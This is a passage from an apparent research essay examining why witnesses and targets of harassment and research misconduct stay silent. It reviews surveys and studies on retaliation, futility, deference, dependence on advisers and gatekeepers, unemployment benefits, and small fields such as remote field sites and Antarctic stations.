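A hypothetical example shows how large the error could be. At one company, 1,000 employees know of misconduct. Half work for vindictive managers, who punish 80 per cent of the people who report. The other half work for decent managers, under whom 20 per cent of those who report suffer a reprisal from someone. Employees can usually tell which kind of manager they have, so 5 per cent of the first group report, compared with 20 per cent of the second. That makes 25 reports under vindictive managers and 100 under decent ones, with 20 cases of retaliation in each group. A survey of these 125 people would find a retaliation rate of 32 per cent, but those who stayed silent faced an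 average risk of about 53 per cent.

Surveys of current staff understate the rate of retaliation when people who suffered it have left. If 125 people at a company reported misconduct and 40 of them suffered retaliation, the rate would be 32 per cent. If half of those 40 then left, a survey of current staff would find only 20 cases among the remaining 105, or 19 per cent. The survey that found a rate of 15 per cent covered only people who were still in work, so it probably missed many who had lost their jobs for reporting.

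There can also be a bias in the opposite direction, and nobody knows which is larger. Cortina and Berdahl found that targets are more likely to report harassment when it is severe or comes from an authority figure. If retaliation is also most likely in those cases, people who reported faced a greater risk of it than those who stayed silent would have faced by reporting.

Retaliation can also be hard to recognise. A poor performance review after a complaint may be a punishment, or the employee may have earned it. Someone may miss out on a job because of a former supervisor's lukewarm reference and never learn why. *Antecedents and Outcomes of Retaliation Against Whistleblowers*, a study of military and civilian staff at a large US base, found that women perceived more retaliation than men. Survey answers alone cannot show how much of this difference came from how others treated the women and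 how much from how the women interpreted that treatment.

Experiments avoid some of these problems because the researcher decides who complains. *Research points to gender disparities in whistleblower retaliation*, from Whistleblowers Blog, describes an experiment in which participants read the same moral objections from either "Kevin" or "Kate". Kate received more hostile reactions, and a powerful position helped protect Kevin but not her. The National Academies cite other experiments in which people reacted with contempt to women and African Americans who said they had experienced discrimination, even after seeing evidence that the discrimination had probably occurred. Participants were reacting to strangers and had nothing at stake, so these experiments are weak evidence about whether a department would dismiss someone. They do show that people with well-founded complaints can still face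 social retaliation.

Oelrich's survey of company employees provides some direct evidence that fear of retaliation keeps people quiet, since this fear counted more heavily among people who had faced a real decision about whether to report. BriefGlance's finding that a third of US workers fear retaliation is less informative, because it does not show how many of them had anything to report. Evidence that retaliation happens also does not prove that fear of it stops people from reporting.

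A person who stays silent also never learns whether her fear was justified. Detert and Edmondson studied beliefs of this kind in *Implicit Voice Theories* (2011). Using interviews in a large company and then surveys of other employees, they identified five rules that people take for granted about speaking up to a boss:

- the boss will take criticism of a project or procedure personally
- one needs solid data or a solution before raising a problem
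- one should not go over the boss's head
- one should not embarrass the boss in front of others
- speaking up will damage one's career

People who held these beliefs more strongly were more likely to stay silent, even after the researchers accounted for other explanations. Some had based their beliefs on general ideas about authority and had never tested them on their current manager. A new postdoc, for example, may arrive with a rule she learned from a bad supervisor in another country. If she always follows it, she won't find out whether it is wrong about her new supervisor.

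The beliefs may still be right. A rule of staying silent can be sensible if it protects someone from a rare but ruinous reprisal, even if her current boss would have listened. Most of Detert and Edmondson's work concerns suggestions and everyday problems, where speaking up is much less risky than accusing the boss of harassment or fraud. Their results suggest that some people overestimate the danger, but not that targets of serious misconduct generally do.

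### Doubt that anything will be done

In *Organizational Silence* (2000), Morrison and Milliken tried to explain why whole workforces keep quiet about problems everyone knows about. They argued that managers often dislike negative feedback and assume that employees are selfish, that management knows best and that disagreement is unhealthy. Such managers centralise decisions and give staff no real way to comment. Employees compare experiences and come to share the belief that speaking up about problems is dangerous and not worth the effort. Morrison and Milliken called the result a climate of silence.

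That paper was theoretical and contained no new data. Milliken, Morrison and Hewlin followed it in 2003 with interviews of 40 employees, most of whom recalled at least one time they had felt unable to raise a concern with a superior. About a quarter mentioned the futility of speaking up, roughly as many as mentioned fear of punishment. The sample is small, and few of the concerns involved serious misconduct, but the interviews suggest that futility is a substantial reason for silence in its own right.

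*A survey of early-career researchers in Australia*, by Christian, Johnstone and colleagues, covered 658 scientists in 2019 who were less than ten years past their doctorate. About 60 per cent said that lack of support from institutional superiors was a problem, and about a third had been affected by harassment from someone in a position of power. A second Australian survey, which most accounts date to 2022, had more than 500 respondents. *Reporting unethical research*, a Future Campus article on both surveys, states that over half of respondents did not believe anyone would act on a complaint about unethical research, and that many feared negative consequences if they complained.

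*Future grim for Australia's research sector*, in The Medical Republic, reports that 48 per cent of respondents to the 2022 survey had experienced harassment or bullying, and that in 74 per cent of these cases the person responsible was their direct supervisor or another senior colleague. While 56 per cent thought their institute would listen to a complaint about bullying, only 26 per cent thought it would act. (A *Nature* news item, reposted by the museum directors' council CAMD, puts the second figure at 22 per cent.) So at least 30 per cent of respondents expected their institute to listen but not to act. A friendlier complaints office would be unlikely to change their minds, because they already expect to be heard.

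Unhappy people may have been more willing to answer, as in the Texas survey of students. The first sample had a similar mix of disciplines to Australia's scientific workforce, but two-thirds of respondents were women. Respondents who did not expect action may have been unsure rather than convinced that nothing would happen.

It is hard to tell whether witnesses are right to doubt that reporting will help. According to Times Higher Education's *‘Questionable’ research practices proliferate under precarity* (2022), one in five respondents to the second survey said that continuing misconduct was a common topic among their peers but that nobody had investigated it. Universities may have ignored complaints, but it is also possible that nobody had complained or that an investigation was under way in confidence. When witnesses stay silent, the university can appear to be doing nothing, which gives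 the next witness a reason not to report. A university that acts on complaints but never tells complainants the outcome adds to the problem.

Some of the pessimism seems to come from experience. In Future Campus' *Research misconduct linked to bullying*, Australia's Early- and Mid-Career Researcher Forum, which represents scientists up to 15 years past their doctorate, says its members have seen institutions investigate cases and then fail to enforce their own policies. The forum argues that universities hire well-known researchers for their grants and citations and do not want to lose them. It adds that several junior whistleblowers have usually had to leave before a university removes such a researcher for bullying. The forum was campaigning for an independent watchdog, so its account is not neutral, but it matches what the biology professor in the National Academies' interviews expected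 of her harasser's large laboratory.

Reporting may be more futile for some types of misconduct than for others. A respondent in *The workplace culture, mental health and wellbeing* wrote that "absolutely nothing can be done about authorship" because of the imbalance of power between junior and senior academics. An authorship dispute often comes down to a student's word against a professor's, whereas an invented dataset leaves evidence that an outsider can check.

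Some people may also have better reason than others to doubt that reporting will help. *Reject or Protect?*, which examines how managers respond to reports of workplace abuse, argues that people find women less credible than men when nothing corroborates their reports, and so take less corrective action. Corroboration removes the doubt about women's credibility and makes action more likely. A woman harassed behind a closed office door usually has no corroboration, so her belief that a complaint would fail may be more accurate than the same belief held by a man who has witnessed plagiarism.

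A report that goes nowhere may also leave the person who made it worse off, even if nobody retaliates. Smith and Freyd use the term "institutional betrayal" for cases in which an institution harms people who depend on it, by failing to prevent abuse or by responding badly when they come forward. In *Dangerous Safe Havens* (2013), they surveyed 345 female college students, most of whom had had at least one unwanted sexual experience. Those who also described institutional betrayal, such as a college making the experience difficult to report, had more anxiety and dissociation (feeling detached from oneself or one's surroundings). This was a single survey, and distressed students may judge their college more harshly, so the betrayal may not have caused the symptoms.

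Training can reduce or increase these doubts. Cortina and Berdahl describe a study that followed one company over time and found that internal complaints of sexual harassment rose after the company trained all its staff. In other research, some trained employees became more cynical about their employer's ability or commitment to prevent harassment. A likely explanation is that training draws attention to the employer's promises, which staff then compare with what they have seen.

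### Deference and power distance

Power distance is the standard term for the acceptance of hierarchy. Geert Hofstede, a Dutch social psychologist, defined it as how far the less powerful members of a society's organisations expect and accept that power is unequal. In *Culture's Consequences* (1980), he compared survey answers from IBM employees in dozens of countries and gave each country a score. Austria scored 11, the United States 40 and Malaysia 104.

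Power distance concerns a person's attitude to hierarchy, which is different from the actual power others have over her. An adviser who controls a student's salary and thesis has power over her whatever she thinks of hierarchy, and a short contract or a junior post adds to that power. Two students may depend equally on the same adviser, yet one argues with him in seminars while the other would consider it disrespectful. If the student who argues with him keeps quiet about his misconduct, deference is probably not the reason.

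Hofstede's power distance index does not separate fear from deference very well. It combined three questions: how often employees were afraid to disagree with their managers, how they thought their own boss made decisions, and what kind of boss they would prefer. The first measures fear, the second describes how the boss behaves, and only the third is clearly about what the employee accepts. A link between a country's score and its reporting rate could therefore come from fear, autocratic managers or deference.

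National scores are also a poor guide to individuals, and Hofstede himself warned against using them that way. Taras, Steel and Kirkman (2016) found that about 80 per cent of the variation in cultural values lies within countries. Knowing that a postdoc comes from Malaysia does little to predict whether she would challenge her supervisor. Nor can one learn much about what a laboratory's head permits by averaging the national scores of its members. A university that used such scores to predict who would report misconduct would mostly be stereotyping.

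In *Employee Voice Behavior* (2009), Botero and Van Dyne asked employees in the United States and Colombia about their own attitudes. In both countries, people who were more accepting of hierarchy spoke up less, and people who had a good relationship with their supervisor spoke up more. This is better evidence for the role of deference than any comparison of countries, but "speaking up" here meant offering ideas and raising concerns about work. The findings may not apply to reporting misconduct, since someone who would never correct the boss's plan might still report him for assault.

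Evidence on whether deference discourages people from reporting harassment is mixed. Cortina and Berdahl's review cites research in which avoidance and denial were more common among women from traditional, patriarchal cultures. But the review also found that targets report authority figures more often than other harassers, and that reporting is more common among people of lower occupational status. Deference alone would produce the opposite pattern. This is probably because harassment by a superior is often more serious, and seriousness outweighs deference. Consistent with this, women in a study of police officers cited by the EEOC formally reported 8 per cent of unwanted touching but 30 per cent of sexual coercion, which usually requires power over the target.

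The armed forces are another useful case because they train people to respect rank. In a study of the US Navy covered by the review, 72 per cent of enlisted women and 54 per cent of female officers who had experienced harassment confronted the harasser in some way. Only 6 to 8 per cent filed a formal complaint. Some of the harassers were probably equals, whom deference would not protect. Still, most of these women were willing to confront their harasser, so their reluctance to complain formally needs an explanation other than deference, such as fear, doubt that a complaint would help, or a belief that they had already dealt with the matter.

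Deference still matters. Most participants in the experiment by Bocchiaro, Van Lange and Zimbardo did as the experimenter asked, although he had little power over their future. Deference may matter most early on, when a student is deciding whether a respected professor's behaviour is wrong. By the time she considers a formal report, she has already overcome some of it. Deference also need not discourage reporting. A student who respects authority may find it easier to complain to the dean than to confront her adviser, provided that she does not see this as going over his head.

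Silence can be widespread without high power distance. Most of the evidence of low reporting rates and doubts about complaints comes from the United States and Australia, which Hofstede scored fairly low on power distance.

### When silence is a reasonable choice

The EEOC's task force repeated a researcher's conclusion that the most "reasonable" course in many workplaces is to avoid reporting harassment. The argument for this has four premises:

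1. A report is about as likely to bring a harmful response as a helpful one.
2. The harm from a bad response is at least as great as the benefit of a good one.
3. The target has an alternative that costs her less, such as avoiding the harasser.
4. She is entitled to decide on the basis of her own interests.

The first premise rests largely on Bergman's research in the armed forces. It may be too pessimistic for a university with a good record and too optimistic for one that protects its prominent academics. A target also has to judge her own institution, and Detert and Edmondson's work suggests that she may use rules she has never tested. The second premise is plausible for someone whose career depends on a few people's opinion of her, since a remedy seldom restores what she lost through the harassment.

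The third argument, from self-interest, is weaker. The Office of the Public Sector Integrity Commissioner of Canada lists the usual choices as leaving, staying silent and speaking up, and the first two often harm the person who chooses them. The National Academies found that harassment does more harm to health and work as it becomes more frequent. They also cite a four-year study of 11,521 servicewomen in which harassment made women more likely to leave the military. Silence usually does much less harm to a witness to data fabrication, so the argument is stronger there. Yet scientists in the US survey by Titus and colleagues said that someone had reported more than half of the incidents they knew of. Many of those who reported presumably cared about the research record as well as themselves.

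That bears on the fourth premise, which is a moral claim that surveys cannot settle. A target seems to have no duty to ruin her career to protect strangers. But if she wants to protect them, their interests should count in her decision.

The calculation itself is simple to write down. Reporting is worth it if

p × B > r × C + e

where p is the chance that a report leads to effective action and B is the value of that action to the person deciding. The chance of retaliation is r, the harm it would do is C, and e is the effort and distress of going through the procedure. Futility means a low p, and fear means a high r or C.

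A hypothetical professor, six months from retirement, knows that a colleague puts his own name on students' papers. He thinks there is only a 3 per cent chance that the university will act, but he values that outcome at 100 units. There is a 5 per cent chance of retaliation, which would do him 20 units of harm, and filling in the form takes 1 unit of effort. The expected benefit is 3 units, and the expected harm and effort total 2, so he should report. When there is little to fear, even a small chance of success is enough, and "nothing will happen" is a weak excuse. The excuse is better if the procedure is long and unpleasant. If reporting took 5 units of effort, the total would rise to 6, and he would be right not to report.

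In the reverse case, a doctoral student's adviser is pressing her for sex at a university that has dismissed other professors for the same thing. She puts the chance that the university will act at 80 per cent and the value of this to her at 100 units, so the expected benefit of reporting is 80. But she also sees a 60 per cent chance that his friends will turn against her, a loss of 200 units, and going through the procedure would be a loss of 5. Her expected loss is 125, so silence is reasonable if she considers only herself. If she also gives 100 units to the safety of the adviser's future students, the expected benefit rises to 160 and she should report.

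If the student counts only her own interests, no improvement in the university's record would be enough to make reporting worthwhile. Even if she were certain that it would dismiss him, the benefit would be 100 and the cost 125. If she kept her original estimate of an 80 per cent chance of dismissal, the chance of retaliation would have to fall below 37.5 per cent, or the university would have to reduce the damage that his friends could do to her.

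## Dependence on advisers, employers and gatekeepers

The student in the last example stood to lose more through her adviser's friends than she could gain from his dismissal. How much they can take from her depends on how much of her future they control and whether she could get what they provide from someone else.

### Emerson's rule

The sociologist Richard Emerson proposed a simple theory of this kind of power. Emerson (1962), in *Power-Dependence Relations*, objected to calling someone powerful without saying over whom, since a professor may dominate his students and still have to please a journal editor. He treated power as a feature of a relationship between two parties, and his rule was:

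power of A over B = dependence of B on A

A person's dependence on someone else grows with how much they want something that the other person can give or withhold. It shrinks with how easily they can get that thing elsewhere, taking into account what they would lose by switching. A doctoral student who could join another laboratory only by starting a new thesis has an alternative, but she would lose so much work by taking it that she remains very dependent on her adviser. Emerson specified only the direction of these relationships and left their exact mathematical form to later research.

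On this definition, power exists even if nobody uses it. Students can keep quiet about an adviser's misconduct even if he has never threatened anyone, because they know what he could do. Power also carries over from one part of life to another. Emerson gave the example of a person who is drawn into crime by someone he depends on for love and respect. Similarly, a student who depends on her adviser for her salary may put up with his remarks about her body, although no rule gives him authority over it.

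Advisers also depend on their students, who do experiments for them. But an adviser can usually recruit another student more easily than a student can find another adviser. This may change late in a project if the student is the only person who can run the equipment.

### What an adviser controls

In most jobs an employer controls a person's salary and one of her references. An academic adviser may also control her data, her place on the list of authors, when she can finish her degree, and sometimes her right to stay in the country.

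*STEM the bullying* (Moss and Mahmoudi, 2021) surveyed 2,006 people, most of them in academic science, about bullying by academic superiors. About 1,130 of those who said they had experienced it answered follow-up questions about specific behaviours.

| What the superior did | Share of targets |
|---|---|
| Cancelled their position or threatened to | 52% |
| Gave them a bad or unfair recommendation | 48% |
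| Took away their funding or threatened to | 43% |
| Broke the rules on authorship | 41% |
| Used their data without acknowledgement | 37% |
| Kept them in the laboratory longer than necessary | 34% |
| Cancelled their visa or threatened to | 9% |

Few targets overall described a threat to their visa because most did not need one. Among targets in science and engineering in the United States, 32 per cent of the international researchers described such a threat. Sixty per cent of them described a threat to their position, compared with 46 per cent of the Americans. A postdoc whose visa depends on her job could lose her home along with her income. Some evidence from other workplaces suggests that this kind of dependence discourages complaints. *When Labor Enforcement and Immigration Enforcement Collide* (Grittner and Johnson, 2021) found that a US immigration enforcement programme made Hispanic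 workers less willing to complain about working conditions, and that injuries then increased.

Only 29 per cent of the targets in Moss and Mahmoudi's survey had reported the bullying to their institution. The main reason for not reporting, given by 61 per cent, was fear of retaliation. Of those who did report, 58 per cent described the outcome as unfair and biased. One target stayed silent because the person responsible held powerful positions at the university and in a national research council, and had already harmed other scientists' careers.

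These percentages do not describe science as a whole. Moss and Mahmoudi recruited participants through advertisements and emails, and 84 per cent said they had experienced bullying, compared with typically 25 to 33 per cent in other academic surveys. The reporting rate could be too high or too low, because people whose complaints had failed may have been especially keen to take part, and so may people who had never dared to complain. The table is more useful for showing what hostile advisers can do than for estimating how often they do it.

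### What happens when one gatekeeper controls most of a field

A gatekeeper is a person or body whose approval people need for jobs, references, publication or funding, such as a journal editor or, in AI safety, one of the few large funders. A simple formula shows why the number of gatekeepers matters. It is only an illustration, and nobody has estimated its terms for a real field:

expected cost of reporting = r × s × V

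Here r is the chance of retaliation, s is the share of a person's future opportunities that the retaliator controls, and V is the value of all those opportunities to her. The product s × V replaces the harm C in the earlier calculation.

A hypothetical postdoc values her future in the field at 100 units and thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that the man she reports will retaliate. Her expected loss is 5 units (0.5 × 0.1 × 100) if he is one of ten independent gatekeepers who each control a tenth of the field, and 35 units (0.5 × 0.7 × 100) if he controls 70 per cent of it.

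Suppose also that she expects a benefit of 20 units from reporting, and that the procedure itself would involve 5 units of effort and distress. In the field with ten gatekeepers, she should report even if retaliation were certain, because her total loss would be only 15 units. In the field with one dominant gatekeeper, she should stay silent unless the chance of retaliation is below about 21 per cent.

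This assumes that the other gatekeepers make up their own minds. If the retaliator tells them that she is difficult or dishonest, and those who believe him control a share k of the remaining opportunities, she loses s + (1 − s) × k of her future opportunities instead of s. The table shows her expected loss, still assuming a 50 per cent chance of retaliation.

| Share of the others who believe him | Ten equal gatekeepers | One gatekeeper with 70% |
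|---|---|---|
| None | 5 | 35 |
| Half | 27.5 | 42.5 |
| All | 50 | 50 |

Talk among gatekeepers does the most damage in the field that looked safer. If half of the others believe him, she stands to lose more than five times as much there, but only about a fifth more in the concentrated field. In the example above, silence becomes her better choice if he convinces just three of the other nine gatekeepers. Talk can also help her if the other gatekeepers believe her and think less of him.

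The formula probably understates the harm of concentration, because a researcher needs only one job, not a fixed share of all jobs. If ten employers would each hire her with a 30 per cent chance, independently of one another, her chance of at least one offer is about 97 per cent. Losing one employer reduces it to 96 per cent, and losing seven reduces it to 66 per cent. Under the formula, losing seven employers is seven times as harmful as losing one, but it reduces her chance of an offer by about 26 times as much.

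The chance of retaliation may also differ between the two fields. A dominant gatekeeper can punish someone at little risk to himself, since few people are in a position to object. But if the gatekeeper is a large organisation, it may have written procedures and outside scrutiny that make personal revenge harder.

### Contracts, rank and research misconduct

Dependence should make people on short contracts less likely to report than people with permanent posts. Horbach and colleagues found this pattern in a survey of 1,126 people at eight European universities, 194 of whom described a case of research misconduct. The case led to a report in 59 per cent of the accounts from permanent staff and 31 per cent of those from temporary staff.

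Horbach and colleagues warned against generalising these proportions. They did not calculate significance levels, and they offered their conclusions as seven propositions for others to test. A gap of 28 points between groups of roughly 107 and 87 people is unlikely to be due to chance alone, but the people who chose to answer may differ from those who did not.

Job security alone does not explain the results by rank. Professors said that 67 per cent of their cases led to a report, compared with 37 per cent for associate professors, 35 per cent for postdocs and 39 per cent for doctoral students. Associate professors and doctoral students had similar rates, although associate professors usually have much safer jobs. If all the professors had permanent posts, a rough calculation gives about 48 per cent for the other permanent staff. Leaving professors out would then shrink the gap between permanent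 and temporary staff from 28 points to about 17.

Doctoral students and postdocs tended to respond less formally. About 30 per cent of them talked to colleagues about the misconduct, compared with 7 per cent of professors. Professors more often told a supervisor or confronted the person responsible. Many of the junior researchers gave reasons that fit Emerson's rule. One said that his former boss was "too powerful in the community", which suggests that dependence can outlast the job. A woman in her sixties, still on a temporary contract after more than 16 years, did nothing because she was completely dependent on the head of her department.

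But some temporary staff did not know where to report. That problem is unrelated to dependence, and a university could fix it with a clear web page.

Junior researchers may be right to expect less from a report than senior researchers do. Professors described a constructive result in 34 per cent of cases and doctoral students in 17 per cent. One doctoral student who complained to an ombudsperson about her supervisor said she had met with disbelief and had not reported any misconduct since.

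Only permanent staff mentioned negative consequences (7 per cent). Horbach and colleagues took this as a sign that the feared consequences seldom happen, at least to temporary staff. That is too optimistic, because most temporary staff described cases nobody had reported, and a researcher who lost her contract after complaining would probably no longer be on the university's mailing list.

People reported clear-cut misconduct more often than disputed practices, and it was also more likely to bring a result. Half of the accounts of falsification described a constructive change, compared with 8 per cent of those about authorship. Vague rules explain some of this difference. Dependence may explain some of the rest, because the head of the project usually decides the order of authors, whereas a plagiarist can be a student or a stranger.

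Differences in who is accused could also explain much of the gap between professors and everyone else. Some of the senior staff who confronted a culprit were dealing with a student, on whom they did not depend, whereas a doctoral student who complains about her supervisor depends on the person she accuses. Horbach and colleagues did not separate their results by the rank of the accused, so it is unclear from the survey whether professors are more willing to report in general or just face less risk from the people they report.

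Gender made little difference to reporting. Men said that 51 per cent of their cases led to a report, compared with 45 per cent for women. This surprised the researchers, who had expected women to report less often because they tend to have less power in universities.

### Why secure people also stay silent

Dependence is only part of the explanation, since professors with permanent posts also leave misconduct unreported. In the European survey, 29 per cent of the professors and 53 per cent of the associate professors said that nobody had reported the case they described.

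Even academics with permanent contracts may stay silent, partly because the contract protects only their salary. They still need colleagues to review their grant applications, share equipment and invite them to join projects. One respondent with a permanent post and more than 16 years' experience expected that saying anything would put them at a disadvantage in every part of the job. Another, a life scientist in a leadership role, described a conference call about a tool her team had developed. A more senior professor wanted to present it as effective before the trial had finished. When she began to explain her team's doubts to the event's sponsor, he muted the call and told her not to mention them. She found this intimidating and gave way.

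Other senior people had the power to act but kept quiet for reasons that had little to do with fear. One professor told a doctoral student not to inform the ethics officer, because he and his colleagues wanted to solve the problem without publicity. In another case, the professor involved decided not to report the problem in order to protect the faculty's reputation. Juniors can also benefit from silence. A doctoral student whose professor had added her name to a paper she had not worked on decided to leave the matter alone because it was good for her career.

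If dependence includes everything a person values, such as the good name of the faculty that the professor protected, Emerson's rule fits every case and predicts nothing. A stricter version would predict that a tenured professor is less likely to report falsification by someone who judges her grant applications than the same falsification by someone in an unrelated field. If she is equally likely to report both, job security matters rather than dependence on the accused.

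Cortina and Berdahl found that targets of lower occupational status reported harassment at a higher rate. This counts against a simple version of the theory that dependence discourages reporting, since such people usually have more to lose. Other factors, such as the severity of the harassment, can evidently outweigh dependence.

### Evidence from unemployment benefits

People on temporary contracts differ from professors in age, experience and knowledge of the rules, so surveys cannot easily isolate the effect of dependence. Economists have a better test, which is to study how complaints change when a change in the law makes losing a job more or less costly. A person's outside option is the best alternative she has if she loses her job. For many employees, this is unemployment benefits while they look for work.

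In *Why is Workplace Sexual Harassment Underreported?*, Dahl and Knepper (2022) used records of sexual harassment charges at the EEOC. Because they could not count unreported incidents, they looked at whether the charges that people did file became stronger. They treated a charge as having merit if the employer settled, the employee withdrew it after receiving some benefit, or the agency found reasonable cause to believe it.

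Their reasoning is that an employee files a charge only if the harassment is bad enough for the likely gain to outweigh the risk of dismissal. When dismissal would harm employees more, those with milder or less certain cases stop filing. Suppose that 100 people would normally file charges and that 21 of the charges have merit. If 24 people with weak cases now stay silent, 21 of the remaining 76 charges have merit, or about 28 per cent. A rise in the share of charges with merit can therefore be a sign that fewer people are reporting harassment.

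North Carolina's cuts to unemployment benefits in July 2013 provided the test. The state lowered the maximum weekly benefit from $535 to $350 and the maximum duration from 26 weeks to 20, and made benefits harder to get. The most that an unemployed person could receive from the state's regular programme fell from about $14,000 to about $7,000. The state made the cuts because its benefits fund was running out of money, which had no obvious connection with harassment.

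In the online appendix to Dahl and Knepper's *Why is Sexual Harassment Underreported?* (*American Economic Review*, March 2026), the share of harassment charges found to have merit in North Carolina rises by 6.7 percentage points relative to other southern states, from 21.1 per cent, after the state cut unemployment benefits. The average payout from an EEOC charge was about $6,000, so an employee dismissed for filing one could lose more in benefits than she was likely to win.

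The number of charges, however, did not change measurably. It should have fallen if the only change had been that people with weaker cases stopped filing. Dahl and Knepper argue that employers tolerate more harassment when they expect fewer complaints, and that charges about this additional harassment replaced the missing ones. They acknowledge that they cannot tell how much of the rise in the merit rate came from silence and how much from worse harassment.

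Dahl and Knepper have to assume that outside options affect the severity of harassment only through people's willingness to file a charge. This is a real weakness, because poor benefits make it harder to resign as well as harder to complain. A harasser who knows that an employee cannot afford to leave may go further, even if she is as willing to report him as before. The study is good evidence that a weaker outside option leaves employees more exposed to harassment, but it is less certain how much of the damage comes from silence. In the 2022 draft, Dahl and Knepper estimated that the cut in benefits had prevented about 307 charges, compared with the 778 that people filed, but the estimate takes no account of any change in harassment.

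They also tested whether the merit rate rises with unemployment, which makes a lost job harder to replace. It does, but the effect is tiny. In the final version, one extra percentage point of unemployment raises the merit rate by about 0.07 points, from an average of 25.5 per cent. Unemployment rose by about 5.5 points in the recession that began in 2007, which would have added only 0.4 points to the merit rate. The rise was clearer in cases where the agency itself found reasonable cause than in settlements. This gives some reassurance about the method, because settlements should account for most of the increase if poorer claimants were just settling more readily.

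Dahl and Knepper also treat Google searches for "sexual harassment in the workplace" as an anonymous measure of how much harassment occurs. These searches rose by about 150 per cent from early 2004 to the peak of unemployment after the recession, while the number of charges changed little. But managers, students and journalists also search for the phrase, and the data cover only the country as a whole, so this comparison deserves much less weight than the North Carolina result.

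Heese and Perez-Cavazos (2021), in *The effect of retaliation costs on employee whistleblowing*, looked at large increases in unemployment benefits and counted the workplace safety complaints that employees made to the regulator. Complaints rose when benefits did. The number of safety violations and penalties also rose, which suggests that many of the new complaints were about real hazards that employees would otherwise not have reported.

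Heese and Perez-Cavazos infer under-reporting more directly than Dahl and Knepper do, because they observe a change in the number of complaints. The effect was concentrated in firms where retaliation was more likely, such as those with poor employee relations or weak internal controls, as one would expect if benefits worked by making retaliation less frightening. The additional complaints may still have been weaker on average than the earlier ones, since the total number of violations found can rise even if a smaller share of complaints leads to one.

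Together, the two studies make it fairly likely that people complain more when they can afford to lose their job. It is less clear how far this applies to universities. Unemployment benefits replace part of a salary, but not a reference, a thesis or a reputation in a small field. A safety inspector can also check a broken guard rail without relying on the complainant's word, which is rarely possible with harassment that happens in private.

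Outside options also differ between disciplines. A computer scientist who falls out with her adviser may find a well-paid job in industry within weeks, while a medieval historian may have to leave her profession. By Emerson's rule, the computer scientist should be freer to report. But if she wants an academic career, a job in industry is only a partial substitute, and her adviser keeps much of his power over her.

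### Ways to reduce dependence

Emerson thought that unequal relationships tend to be unstable, because the stronger party is tempted to use his power and the weaker one then looks for relief. The easiest relief is often to change one's own values so that giving in hurts less. A student whose adviser shouts at her every week may come to think that this is how good science gets done. She suffers less but depends on him just as much, and she is less likely to see his behaviour as something to report. Moss and Mahmoudi suggest that scientists who trained under an abusive superior may later expect their own students to earn their place by enduring the same treatment.

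Emerson identified four changes that would make the relationship itself more equal:

- the weaker party comes to care less about what the stronger one controls
- the weaker party finds other sources of it
- the stronger party comes to care more about what the weaker one provides
- the stronger party loses his alternatives to the weaker one

A student who has decided to leave academia needs her adviser's support less, so she can report him at little risk to her new career, but the field loses her. Students who stay would depend less on one adviser if several people mentored them, as the National Academies advise, or if the department guaranteed their funding. A university could also give an adviser a greater stake in his students' success by making his promotion depend partly on whether they finish their degrees and do well afterwards, though this might also tempt him to hide their complaints.

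The fourth usually requires the weaker parties to act together. An adviser with five doctoral students can replace one who complains while the other four keep the laboratory running. If all five complain and refuse to work with him, he has no data for his next grant application. Each student would be much safer complaining with the group than alone, provided the other four join her.

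## Small fields where everyone knows everyone

In a small field, people who suffer for making a complaint often can't escape the consequences by changing jobs, because other employers may already know them or the person they reported. In a larger field, an accountant who reports her manager for harassment can usually apply to a firm where nobody has heard of either of them.

Here, a field is small if it has few employers, references travel by word of mouth, and people can easily guess who made a complaint. A person who wants to leave may have only two or three other places to go, and none of them may have a vacancy. Leaving her old boss off her list of referees won't protect her, because the new employer will ring someone who knows him. If only two people worked closely with the accused, a promise of confidentiality does little to hide which of them complained. By the formula in the previous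 section, moving helps only if the retaliator controls a small share of the field and the other gatekeepers ignore him.

A large discipline can contain small fields. Biology has thousands of employers, but a biologist who studies one species of lemur may depend on the few people who run research camps where it lives. Effective altruism may also be a small field in this sense.

The National Academies warn that in small, highly specialised parts of science and medicine, a reputation as a complainer can effectively end a woman's career. Even if she gets away from the harasser, the few similar training programmes may not accept her. The claim is plausible, but the committee took it from a 2004 work by Gold and gave no figures for how often this happens. One woman interviewed for the committee believed that retaliation for a complaint had forced her out of her field.

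Leaving quietly can also damage a reputation. One geoscientist dropped out of a major research project because her mentor had raped her. Her supervisors never learned why she left. She thought they saw her as a failure and had stopped inviting her to join other projects. In a larger field she might have found colleagues who had never heard of the project.

### Field sites and Antarctic stations

Scientists who work at remote sites often live with their co-workers, and may have no easy way to leave. Clancy, Nelson and colleagues (2014), in *Survey of Academic Field Experiences (SAFE)*, questioned 666 people about their experiences at such sites. About three-quarters were women, and most were anthropologists or archaeologists. Of those who answered, 64 per cent had experienced harassment, which included sexual jokes and remarks about differences between men's and women's minds, and 22 per cent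 had experienced unwanted sexual contact. Women mostly described harassment by people senior to them, while men mostly described harassment by their peers.

Only about a fifth of those who had experienced harassment knew of an easy way to report it at the time. Harassment was reported by 78 people (about 18 per cent of those who experienced it) and assault by 37 (about 26 per cent). Fewer than one in five of those who reported were satisfied with the outcome.

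These reporting rates are higher than the 2 to 7 per cent found in studies of universities, but this is weak evidence against the idea that people in small fields are less likely to report misconduct. Clancy and colleagues asked about each person's most notable incident, which was probably more serious than average. They also recruited through social media and encouraged people to share the survey, so they could not estimate how common harassment or reporting was among field scientists in general.

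The researchers suggested that trainees may be especially reluctant to report because they know how hard it is to find a post in a small discipline, but the survey did not measure this. The lack of any known reporting procedure is a simpler explanation for much of the failure to report, and it has more to do with remoteness than with the number of employers.

Clancy also interviewed 26 of the respondents by telephone. These interviews, which Nelson and colleagues published in 2017 and the National Academies quote, are better evidence of how a small field traps people. One woman's research had come to focus on a region where her harasser was well known. She kept up a distant professional relationship with him because her future work there might depend on it, while he seemed to expect her to become his next mistress. Moving to another university would not have helped her, because he would still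 have been at the same sites.

Antarctica has a more organised reporting system. The National Science Foundation (NSF) runs three stations there and relies on a contractor for logistics, according to the NSF Office of Inspector General's *Review of NSF's U.S. Antarctic Program Sexual Harassment Prevention and Response* (2024). According to NSF (2025), an assessment it commissioned and released in August 2022 found that harassment, stalking and assault were continuing problems, that staff did not trust the NSF or its contractors to respond, and that the ways to report had gaps.

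The NSF then opened a 24-hour helpline and sent a confidential victim advocate to Antarctica for the summer season, with another available remotely in winter. It also introduced a case-tracking system, compulsory bystander training and guidance on retaliation. The NSF says more of its inspector general's staff now visit the station.

In 2024 the NSF surveyed people who had worked in Antarctica since 2022. Of the 2,760 people invited, 679 responded. About 41 per cent of those who completed the questions on their own experiences had encountered at least one form of harassment or assault, most often sexual remarks.

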